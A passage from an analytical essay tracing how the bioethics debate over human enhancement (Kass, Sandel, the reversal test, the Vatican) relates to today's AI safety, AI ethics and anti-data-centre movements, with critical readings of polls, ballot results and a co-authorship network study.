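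The evidence about effective altruists and rationalists is no better. In *There’s a whole chapter in superintelligence on human intelligence enhancement*, two of them argued over whether there is "a lot of support" in their communities for "liberal eugenics", which leaves genetic choices to parents. One cited a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as evidence, though a book by one philosopher can't settle what those communities support. The other replied that the chapter describes five possible routes to superintelligence, including AI and brain implants, without necessarily recommending them.

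A survey of these communities and of AI researchers would help, but only if it asked separately about longer lives, altered children and AI successors. Someone who wants a cure for Alzheimer's and someone who wants robots to replace humanity could both agree that humanity should "overcome its biological limits".

The wish for longer lives doesn't divide the AI camps. Max More opposes a pause partly because he hopes AI will prevent deaths from ageing. Another commenter on MIRI's update supported a moratorium on general AI but wanted longevity research to continue during it, and thought this research could make great progress without general AI.

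## What became of the bioconservatives

Bioconservatives have lost ground on embryo selection in the United States, where companies now sell parents tests that they say can predict a child's IQ. They have done better on genetic alteration. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Some of the journals, churches and think tanks that opposed enhancement have taken up the issue of AI, and a few have found allies among the scientists who fear it.

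### Repugnance, effort and giftedness

Leon Kass wrote "The Wisdom of Repugnance" in 1997, a few months after Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. He observed that most people recoil from human cloning but cannot say exactly why, just as they recoil from incest between consenting adults. He called this reaction "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He admitted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now accept some things that used to revolt them. He therefore also argued that a clone would live in the shadow of the person it copied, and that parents who chose a child's entire genome would be manufacturing the child.

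Many white Americans once felt a similar revulsion at interracial marriage, so anyone who relies on disgust needs a way to tell wisdom from prejudice. Kass's reasons might provide one, but then the argument depends on those reasons, and disgust is only a sign that such reasons may exist.

*Beyond Therapy*, the report that Kass's council published in 2003, relied less on disgust. The council found the line between therapy and enhancement too blurred to settle what people should do, and worried more about effort. An athlete who trains can see how practice makes him faster, but a drug changes his body in a way he doesn't experience or understand, so the council thought the achievement would be less his own. This is a better argument against steroids than against altered genes, since a child with an engineered memory would still have to study. The council also thought people take life seriously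 partly because it is short. The report recommended no new laws.

Francis Fukuyama, who sat on the council, was more concerned with politics. He believed that human rights rest on human nature, which he defined as the traits typical of our species that come from genes rather than upbringing. His "Factor X" was the combination of all human qualities, such as reason and language, rather than any single one, so altering one part might damage the whole. He feared that if rich parents bought their children better genes, those children would one day demand superior rights. Bostrom replied that democracies already give equal rights to people of very unequal ability. This shows that equal rights don't depend on equal talents, but a genetically enhanced elite might still stop respecting those rights.

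The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel, another member, supported research on embryonic stem cells and was no religious conservative. In *The Case Against Perfection*, a 2004 essay he later expanded into a book, he rejected the common objection that designing children takes away their freedom, arguing that nobody chooses their own genes anyway. He was more worried about the parents, because he thought a child's talents are a gift and that parents who try to control them lose what the theologian William May called "openness to the unbidden".

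Sandel added an argument about solidarity. Healthy people share insurance with the sick because nobody knows who will fall ill next, and they would leave the pool if they could be certain of staying well. Similarly, successful people who know they were lucky have a reason to help the less fortunate, and he expected them to lose it if everyone's abilities came from somebody's choice. Sandel's prediction may be too gloomy, because countries with public health care make everyone pay in, however healthy they are. And a child with engineered talents would still be lucky to have parents who could afford them.

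### A treaty to protect the species

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi wanted an international treaty to address such worries. Their 2002 article in the American Journal of Law & Medicine included a draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Governments that joined would have to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with altered inheritable genes.

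Bioconservatives such as George Annas argued that because changing the human species affects everyone, no scientist, company or country has the right to do so alone, and only a body answerable to the whole world could give permission. They also feared that enhanced and unenhanced people might kill each other, which Annas had called "genetic genocide" in 2001.

There are many steps between correcting one gene in one embryo and creating a hostile species, and people could stop at any of them. The treaty would have banned the first step, even to spare a child a fatal disease. Supporters could answer that no later stopping point would be as clear.

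No country adopted their draft. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. A 1997 Council of Europe convention already barred inheritable modification in the countries that ratified it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later jailed him under domestic law.

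### The reversal test and the poisoned water

Bostrom and Toby Ord published the best-known reply to the bioconservatives in 2006. They suspected that much opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. Psychologists had found this bias in trivial choices. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, although students given a free choice between the two divided almost evenly.

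Under the reversal test, anyone who opposes raising human intelligence must say whether lowering it would be better. Someone who rejects both changes must believe that it is already at, or very near, its best level. That would be a surprising coincidence, because evolution selected for reproduction rather than wellbeing. Someone who can't explain the coincidence probably has status quo bias.

Disruption is one good explanation for rejecting both an increase and a decrease in intelligence. Suppose that raising average IQ by five points would eventually bring 8 units of benefit, that lowering it by five would do 8 units of harm, and that either change would do another 10 units of harm because schools and employers would have to adapt. The net effect would be 8 − 10 = −2 for raising it and −8 − 10 = −18 for lowering it, so someone who believes these numbers can reject both changes without bias.

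Bostrom and Ord devised a second test, the double reversal, for people who give such reasons. In their scenario, a poison that slightly damages the brain has got into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors give everyone a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear by itself, which will make people cleverer than ever. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the authorities should put more poison in the water to prevent this.

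The objector's numbers imply that they should poison the water, because the rise in intelligence would still leave everyone 2 units worse off. Hardly anyone would agree, which suggests that few people really think the disruption would outweigh the benefit. But many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them, so they might refuse whatever the numbers were.

The tests also don't answer every bioconservative argument, because they consider only the consequences of raising or lowering a trait. Sandel objects to how trying to design a child affects the parents. He could believe that people would be better off if they were more intelligent and still oppose engineering them, and he would object just as much to parents who designed a less intelligent child. Annas feared a growing gap between two groups, which could do harm even if the average level of the trait rose. Bostrom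 and Ord's argument works best against people who predict that smarter humans would make the world worse but can't say how.

### From bioethics to AI on the American right

The journal The New Atlantis is a well-documented link between the enhancement debate and AI. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, helped launch it in 2003, and Kass wrote against the pursuit of "ageless bodies" in its first issue. Yuval Levin, one of its first editors, also directed the staff of Kass's council.

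The journal's more recent writing on technology is only partly hostile. The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?*, a review of James Pethokoukis's book on conservative futurism, welcomes many of his plans for housing, energy and infrastructure. It objects that he treats politics as an obstacle to progress, when people disagree about what progress is for. Pethokoukis praises Prometheus, who defied the gods to bring humanity fire. The reviewer prefers Janus, the Roman god who looks to the past as well as the future, and asks how technology could strengthen traditions instead of dissolving them. The review lists several questions a conservative futurist should answer, including surveillance and online pornography. Kass would have recognised the one that follows them, whether to "tamper with our natures" through extreme life extension, artificial wombs or uploading, but by 2024 it was one concern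 among several.

The Ethics and Public Policy Center has moved in the same direction. Clare Morell, who works there on technology and families, is best known for urging parents to keep children away from smartphones and social media. In January 2025 she and four co-authors published a technology agenda for the right, built around the needs of the family, in the religious magazine First Things. Her concern is what companies do to children after they are born, whereas the think tank's older bioethicists worried about how parents would make them.

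Evangelicals took up the question of AI's moral status early. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI. Its signatories said that people should never assign technology human worth, dignity or moral agency.

On the populist right, Steve Bannon's programme War Room has an editor for transhumanism, Joe Allen. His 2023 book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* has a foreword by Bannon. Allen treats AI, brain implants and genetic engineering as parts of one project to merge people with machines. Gebru and Torres, who would share few of his political views, also trace the drive for AGI to transhumanism.

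Allen draws heavily on transhumanist writing, so in one sense the enhancement movement influenced Bannon's circle by giving it something to oppose. Kass's influence is less clear, because right-wing broadcasters had taken up the subject years before War Room existed. By 2012 Alex Jones's website Infowars was accusing the United Nations of planning a transhumanist future in which man is obsolete, and the Christian writer Tom Horn was warning that Satan would use enhancement to breed hybrids of angels and humans. Jones may have influenced Bannon's listeners more than Kass's council did.

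### The Vatican on machines and persons

The Catholic Church came to oppose the redesign of human beings without prompting from transhumanists. In 1987, a year before the first issue of *Extropy*, the Vatican issued an instruction on reproduction that rejected attempts to produce children with chosen qualities as contrary to human dignity. Pope John Paul II founded the Pontifical Academy for Life in 1994 to study such questions, and the academy later added AI to its work. In November 2025 it held a congress on AI and medicine, and Leo XIV (2025) sent his good wishes in *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants*.

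*Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Its introduction refers to the "res novae", or new things, of our time, recalling *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII defended workers against the owners of industry. Much of the first two chapters covers the Church's social teaching since then. The pope therefore places AI in a tradition about labour and economic power as well as one about embryos, although he bases both on the belief that every human being is an image of God.

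The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* describes the encyclical as continuing the Church's recent warnings about the "serious dangers of transhumanism and posthumanism", but reports that most of the text is about the risks of AI and how to reduce them. The pope wants to "disarm" AI, which he explains as keeping it from dominating humanity and freeing the technology from monopolistic control, and a socialist could support the second aim without any view on human nature.

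Leo XIV (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October 2026 in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, which offered a group of scientists five considerations, none of them about human enhancement. The second was that machines are tools and not persons. Quoting his encyclical, he said that artificial intelligences have no body, do not experience joy or pain and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. He warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

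The first of these two arguments depends on a claim about minds that transhumanists have long rejected. Their 1998 declaration called for the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. The second argument would hold even if the pope were wrong about minds, because a company could still use an AI's legal personhood to avoid paying for the damage its product does, much as business owners sometimes use shell companies.

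Leo's other points were close to those of the AI safety camp. He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control, and that people must sometimes reject a use of AI altogether. Quoting the encyclical again, he also said that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge, a theme technoprogressives would like.

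The meeting is better evidence of an alliance than any similarity of wording. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with the Future of Life Institute, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Tallinn co-founded the institute, and its chairman, Max Tegmark, complained to the meeting that AI executives talk about humans becoming the first species to "design our own descendants". Stuart Russell said the leading developers admit there is a good chance that everyone will die if they succeed.

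The Vatican has also been talking to the AI industry. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that these conversations began nearly a decade ago and that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke at the encyclical's launch in May. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often accuses AI companies of exaggeration, attended the October meeting and endorsed all five of the pope's points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). People can evidently agree with Leo about AI without sharing his beliefs about embryos.

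### The statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute had brought religious conservatives and AI scientists together a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) reported that the institute had organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

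*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names many of the first signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the pope on AI. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

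People could sign the statement without sharing a view of human nature. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, its concerns include "human economic obsolescence", losses of freedom, dignity and control, and possible extinction. The religious leaders mostly stressed concerns other than dignity. Kim warned against machines that "we cannot control". Moore wanted AI tools that cure diseases, and called creating superintelligent machines unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Russell said the statement was not really a ban, because it only asked for adequate safety measures.

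Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a weak objection to this position. People can oppose superintelligence without thinking that today's AI is at the ideal level, and several of the signatories asked for better medical tools. They are worried about a particular danger that they think begins when machines outperform people at most tasks.

The condition about public support resembles the rule that Annas and his co-authors wanted in 2002, that nobody may change the future of the species without the world's permission. But consent is a common democratic idea, and the institute could easily have taken it from another source.

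The institute also published a poll in which about 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people can dislike the current lack of regulation without opposing a race, and others may have had no opinion. The 64% figure is a better guide, although the institute was campaigning for that position. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which also reports the poll, discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher.

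The list of names fits Hughes's prediction of alliances across left and right, but the alliances themselves match it less closely. He expected bioconservatives of the left and right to unite against transhumanists and their allies. In 2025, religious conservatives instead joined a campaign run by an institute that Tallinn helped start, and relied on scientists who take Bostrom's warnings seriously. These groups shared a fear of an uncontrollable machine, but they would probably still disagree about human enhancement.

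The alliance may therefore last only as long as the danger does. If scientists learned to control superintelligence and the public approved, both conditions for lifting the prohibition would be met. Someone who hopes for a posthuman future could then support building superintelligence, while Moore would presumably still think it immoral. For now, the institute is trying to widen the coalition. In March 2026 it announced a declaration of principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups, and presented it as the start of a "pro-human" movement.

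### Forty-one votes on data centres

The local ballots of 3 November 2026 offer a different kind of evidence, because ordinary voters decided them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the 41 measures for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. They fall into these groups:

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans on data centres | 5 | Approved |
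| Partial bans, such as bans on large centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning and other steps to let projects go ahead | 6 | Rejected |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

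Voters sided with the industry in Harwood but favoured limits everywhere else that voted, as they had in all six of the year's earlier local measures.

The result is lopsided, but it can't be treated as a national vote. According to Ballotpedia's descriptions, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and four of those concerned separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington. Nine measures had no legal force. Local measures also tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, so the towns that voted may be more hostile to such projects than other towns.

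Reporters found that complaints about data centres were mostly practical. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, listed electricity bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI development. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasised utility costs and pollution, and noted that Black environmental organisers had been fighting on these issues for years. These campaigners show no obvious influence from Kass or the pope.

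Some of the measures suggest the same motives. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. The rule would apply to a large factory as well as a data centre. Perry, another Ohio community, demanded financial guarantees from developers of very large data centres who want certain tax breaks. Such guarantees would do little to address the objection that AI is an insult to human dignity.

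This evidence is limited because towns can regulate land and buildings but can't ban a way of training AI. A voter who feared superintelligence, or thought chatbots were corrupting children, would have had to support the same zoning rule as a neighbour worried about the water supply, so the five full bans could reflect either motive. Concerns about jobs are also hard to classify as local or about AI, since a data centre brings construction work to a town while the AI it runs may replace workers elsewhere.

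The votes therefore give Hughes's theory little support. AI Populists and MAGA Populists took the same side, as he might have predicted, but no new political axis is needed to explain that. People of all parties have long united against airports, prisons and rubbish dumps near their homes.

A survey could separate the motives by describing the same data center to different groups of voters, telling some that it would train AI and others that it would store hospital records. Researchers would also tell half of each group that the owner had agreed to cover any rise in local power bills. If that promise won over most opponents, money was probably their main concern. If voters accepted the hospital records but refused the AI, they were objecting to something about AI itself, and the researchers could then ask whether it was jobs, safety or human dignity.

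## Where the AI ethics camp came from

The AI ethics camp shares left-wing bioconservatives' worries about inequality, eugenics and unaccountable companies. Research on discrimination, labour and surveillance, by people who took no part in the left's campaign against genetic enhancement, explains much more of the field than that campaign does. However, several of the field's best-known writers did come to AI from the politics of biology.

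### The Center for Genetics and Society

Hughes listed the Center for Genetics and Society (CGS) among the left bioconservatives. According to CGS's *Our Story*, Californian environmental activists Richard Hayes and Marcy Darnovsky met at a progressive study group in 1998 and founded CGS in 2001. They thought scientists and futurists were promoting "enhancements" with eugenic overtones, and that few people were answering them. CGS's *The New Technologies of Human Genetic Modification* (2002) called for national and global bans on human cloning and inheritable genetic modification, and for regulation of all other human genetic technologies.

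The Center for Genetics and Society (CGS) soon took up issues closer to those of AI ethics. It opposed California's $3 billion stem cell programme in 2004 and later campaigned for safeguards for women who provided eggs for research. It also lists among its work a 2009 report on race and biotechnology and a 2013 symposium on disability and eugenics.

The Center for Genetics and Society (CGS) turned to AI much later. It republished Torres's article on the TESCREAL acronym in June 2023, and Gebru and Torres's paper in 2024. Its late 2023 post *AI and Human Gene Editing* sided with Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, who wants people to focus on the harm AI already does. CGS also had its own reason to watch the donors behind AI safety. The post reported that Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $482,000 to Malcolm and Simone Collins, campaigners for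 higher birth rates who were expecting a baby they had selected for intelligence.

These dates make it unlikely that AI ethics grew out of CGS, because the field had had its own conference since 2018. Republishing an article is also weak evidence of a connection, because the CGS website carries other outlets' work on topics as varied as surrogacy and IQ tests. In April 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) was still sending its subscribers news about gene-edited embryos.

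CGS's most distinctive belief doesn't seem to have passed to AI ethics either. In 2002 CGS described inheritable modification as "arguably the most consequential technological threshold in all of human history". The AI safety camp writes about superintelligence in much the same way, while many people in AI ethics think such talk distracts from the harm existing products do.

### From genes to data

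Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, has the clearest links to both debates. She held a fellowship in genetics and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 2008 to 2010, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ruha Benjamin* (2024). Her first book, *People's Science* (2013), was about the stem cell programme that CGS had opposed. The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology* summarises her finding that the programme silenced poor and disabled research subjects, although it was supposed to take their concerns into account. CGS featured her work in an online interview series in 2013. In 2019 she published *Race After Technology*, about how software that seems neutral can reproduce racial discrimination.

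In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, Benjamin (2024) recalls giving a talk called "Are Robots Racist?" in autumn 2016, after several newspaper headlines about biased algorithms caught her attention. She doesn't credit the enhancement debate with drawing her to AI. The headlines had already appeared, so other people were arguing publicly about biased algorithms before her talk. The magazine Full Stop places her *Race After Technology* among recent books on surveillance and biased software, such as Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016).

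She also kept working on genetics. According to ACSA (2019), whose leadership summit she addressed, she was working on a book about population genomics at the same time as *Race After Technology*. More recently she has connected the two subjects. The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’* quotes a talk in which she said that billionaires who build bunkers against an AI apocalypse and try to "disrupt death through cryopreservation" can't be trusted with the common good. Her 2024 essay appeared in a series on the legacies of eugenics that CGS had helped launch that April. By then the two debates were linked, but AI ethics was already well established.

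Alondra Nelson, another sociologist, studied African Americans who take DNA tests to trace their ancestry. She told Angrist (2017), in *Q&A with Alondra Nelson*, that she had wondered why anyone who knew the history of eugenics would mail their saliva to a company. She found that the people she interviewed were suspicious but also curious, and she called them "science geeks". She joined the board of Data & Society, a research institute on the social effects of technology, in 2016, and the academic council of the AI Now Institute in 2017 (Institute for Advanced Study, 2019). At the White House, she led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in 2022.

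Nelson explicitly used genetics as a model for AI in her Science article "An ELSI for AI: Learning from Genetics to Govern Algorithms", listed on her Institute for Advanced Study page. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, which the Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget to study. The article documents a link from the governance of genetics to that of AI, but not from the quarrel over enhancement. ELSI researchers asked, for example, whether insurers and employers should see people's genetic test results, and someone can care about that without having a view on designer babies. When Nelson explained the origins of the blueprint in BigDATAwire, she cited wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and biased decisions about medical care, housing and jobs.

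Benjamin and Nelson may have brought the methods of a shared discipline to AI. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. Scholars of science and technology studies had studied genetics long before they studied AI. If they applied the same questions to AI, then AI ethics and the criticism of genetics share an origin, and neither had to grow out of the other.

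Many other leading figures have no such history. Emily Bender, who wrote a famous 2021 critique of large language models with Gebru and others, said in Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* that all her degrees are in linguistics. Gebru trained in computer vision.

### Disability and the ranking of minds

Disability scholars were among the strongest critics of genetic selection. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued in the 1990s that prenatal testing encourages parents to judge a whole child by a single trait. She also thought much of the hardship disabled people face comes from discrimination and badly designed surroundings, which no genetic test can fix. Benjamin took up the subject too. The bibliography *Ruha Benjamin's Website* (2026) lists a "disability justice approach to genetic engineering" that she published in spring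 2016, a few months before her talk on robots.

Similar arguments now appear in writing about AI. Quinn (2026) reviews *Disabling Intelligences*, a 2025 book by Rua Williams of Purdue University. Williams argues that eugenicists divided lives into worthy and unworthy ones, and that the AI industry now divides minds in the same way. The argument applies better to software that scores job interviews, which may mark down a candidate who speaks unusually, than to a spam filter, which doesn't rank people's minds. Williams partly allows for this by dividing what people call AI into six kinds of system.

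Williams also describes a "Disability Diversion", in which developers justify a product by promising it will help disabled people but don't design it around what those people want. The criticism could apply to brain implants, which companies test on paralysed patients while some of their backers hope to enhance everyone. Those patients may still benefit a great deal, so whether the implants are a diversion depends on how much say the patients have in the design.

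Williams's book is good evidence that the criticism of eugenics has reached AI ethics, but disabled people also had more direct reasons to object to automated decisions. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care people received. Some severely disabled people lost many hours a week, and several of them sued the state.

### Medical students, defendants and faces

Complaints about discriminatory software are as old as organised transhumanism. In 1988, the year the first issue of *Extropy* came out, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had screened applicants with a computer program that marked down women and people with non-European names. Its designer had built it to imitate the choices of earlier selectors.

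The modern field formed in the 2010s around similar cases. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to help judge whether a defendant would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group.

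Both sides could be right, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, V the share of those rated high risk who do reoffend, and M the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of harmless people it wrongly rates as high risk is then

F = [p/(1 − p)]·[(1 − V)/V]·(1 − M)

Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend. In each of two groups, 60% of the people it flags do reoffend, and it misses 40% of those who reoffend. If half of one group reoffends and 30% of the other does, the program wrongly flags 40% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group but only about 17% in the second. Unless the program predicts perfectly, its designers cannot make all three rates equal across groups that reoffend at different rates, so they have to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. Arrest records make the problem harder, because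 reoffending rates based on them also reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Researchers could work all of this out from statistics and court records, without reading anything about human enhancement.

Computer scientists began holding workshops on fairness in machine learning in 2014, and these led to the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, now called FAccT. Buolamwini and Gebru presented *Gender Shades* at its first meeting in 2018. *Gender Shades* tested three companies' gender classification programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness, and it underestimated Black patients'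 needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Silva and Oduro cite both studies as origins of AI ethics.

Silva and Oduro also sorted 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 by main subject:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 23.1% |
| Information, society and values | 723 | 17.1% |
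| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 4.6% |
| Participation and power | 194 | 4.6% |
| Governance and law | 183 | 4.3% |
| Auditing | 178 | 4.2% |

They divided these groups into 20 narrower subjects, none of which is genetics or human enhancement. They drew their categories from existing lists of AI harms, so they might have filed an isolated paper on eugenics under another subject, but they would probably have noticed a large body of such work.

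Labour and policing are smaller subjects at these conferences than in public debate. Only 58 papers were mainly about labour and data work, and 27 about surveillance and policing. Journalists, lawyers and trade unions have done much of the work on both subjects. But some of the concern about labour came from inside the field. In 2011 three language researchers, Karën Fort, Gilles Adda and Kevin Cohen, criticised their colleagues' use of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for very low pay.

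Many fairness researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. They may have taken this idea from critics of genetics such as CGS, which promoted the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts's book on that theme, *Fatal Invention*, in 2011. But anthropologists and sociologists had been making the argument for decades, so fairness researchers could have learned it from many other sources.

The enhancement debate entered AI ethics more clearly through Torres, a former longtermist philosopher who turned against the movement and then wrote with Gebru. Gebru had been studying biased software for years before the two published their thesis. It gave AI ethics a history of its opponents, but the field already had its own research agenda.

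### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap*, which Roytburg and Miller released in December 2025, maps how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are today. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

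The study labelled each paper by its keywords. It classed 2,874 papers with only safety terms as pure safety, 2,959 with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and 609 with both as mixed. It labelled authors the same way, using all their papers, then linked those who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

The main finding is that 83.1% of links join two people in the same field. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links are to others in safety, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% are to others in ethics. For every link between the fields, there are therefore 2.77 links within safety (0.735/0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682/0.318), so links within a field make up 4.92 of every 5.92. If the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had paired up at random, about half of the links would be within a field.

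The calculation has no separate category for the mixed authors, who were 2,328 of the 4,564 people on the map (51%). Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side. The same data could illustrate an overlap between the fields, but that would exaggerate in the other direction, since a single mention of "data privacy" in a safety paper is enough to make its authors mixed.

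Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a handful of people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics, since a few very prolific people connect almost any research network. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging to 5% of papers, but their results are about 5% of authors.

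A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. Ethics researchers are not especially close to one another either. Only 15.0% of ethics pairs are within five steps, slightly less than the share of safety–ethics pairs. This fits a field with several separate origins better than it fits a tight-knit movement.

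The safety label is also very broad. Silva and Oduro compared their first-round labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but only 27% of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro classed most of the remaining safety papers as work on reliability or as general machine learning. Many of the "safety" researchers on the map may therefore have no connection to the camp that fears a catastrophe.

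Co-authorship data can't show where either field came from. Two fields that developed separately could produce the same pattern as one movement that split bitterly. The data also start in 2020, when both fields already existed. Differences in methods and venues could explain much of the gap. Silva and Oduro found that 38% of safety papers analyse the inner workings of models, compared with 2% of ethics papers, while ethics researchers are about ten times as likely to study people. About a third of ethics papers appear at three specialist conferences that publish very little safety work.

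A historian could find better evidence of the camp's origins by checking how often fairness papers published before 2018 cited Kass, McKibben, CGS or other critics of enhancement. If they almost never did, any influence from the enhancement debate was probably limited to a few sociologists and disability scholars.

### No obvious home for technoprogressives

Bristow and colleagues think the division into ethics and safety is misleading. In their view, people disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control, and about whether to help the greatest number or those who are worst off. Someone could change their mind on the first point, and so change camps, while their intellectual ancestry stayed the same. Their paper is an essay and not a survey, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of it.

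They name about ten groups besides ethics and safety, including e/acc, open-source developers and libertarians, but not technoprogressives. Gage's map of six factions also leaves them out. Technoprogressives may be too few to list, since the WTA probably had only about 800 of them in 2007.

Old disagreements make it hard for people who want democratic control of technology to join the AI ethics camp, even though they might seem to belong there. Hughes's WTA opposed the worldwide ban on inheritable modification that CGS wanted. The IEET is open to public work on artificial general intelligence, which Gebru and Torres consider inherently unsafe.

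Technoprogressives have more in common with Gage's AI Populists, who share their concern about who controls AI. There is no sign that the AI Populists got this concern from Hughes. One of their main groups, the Guardrails Alliance, raises money from AI workers and unions of teachers and professors, who have their own reasons to worry about their employers' power.
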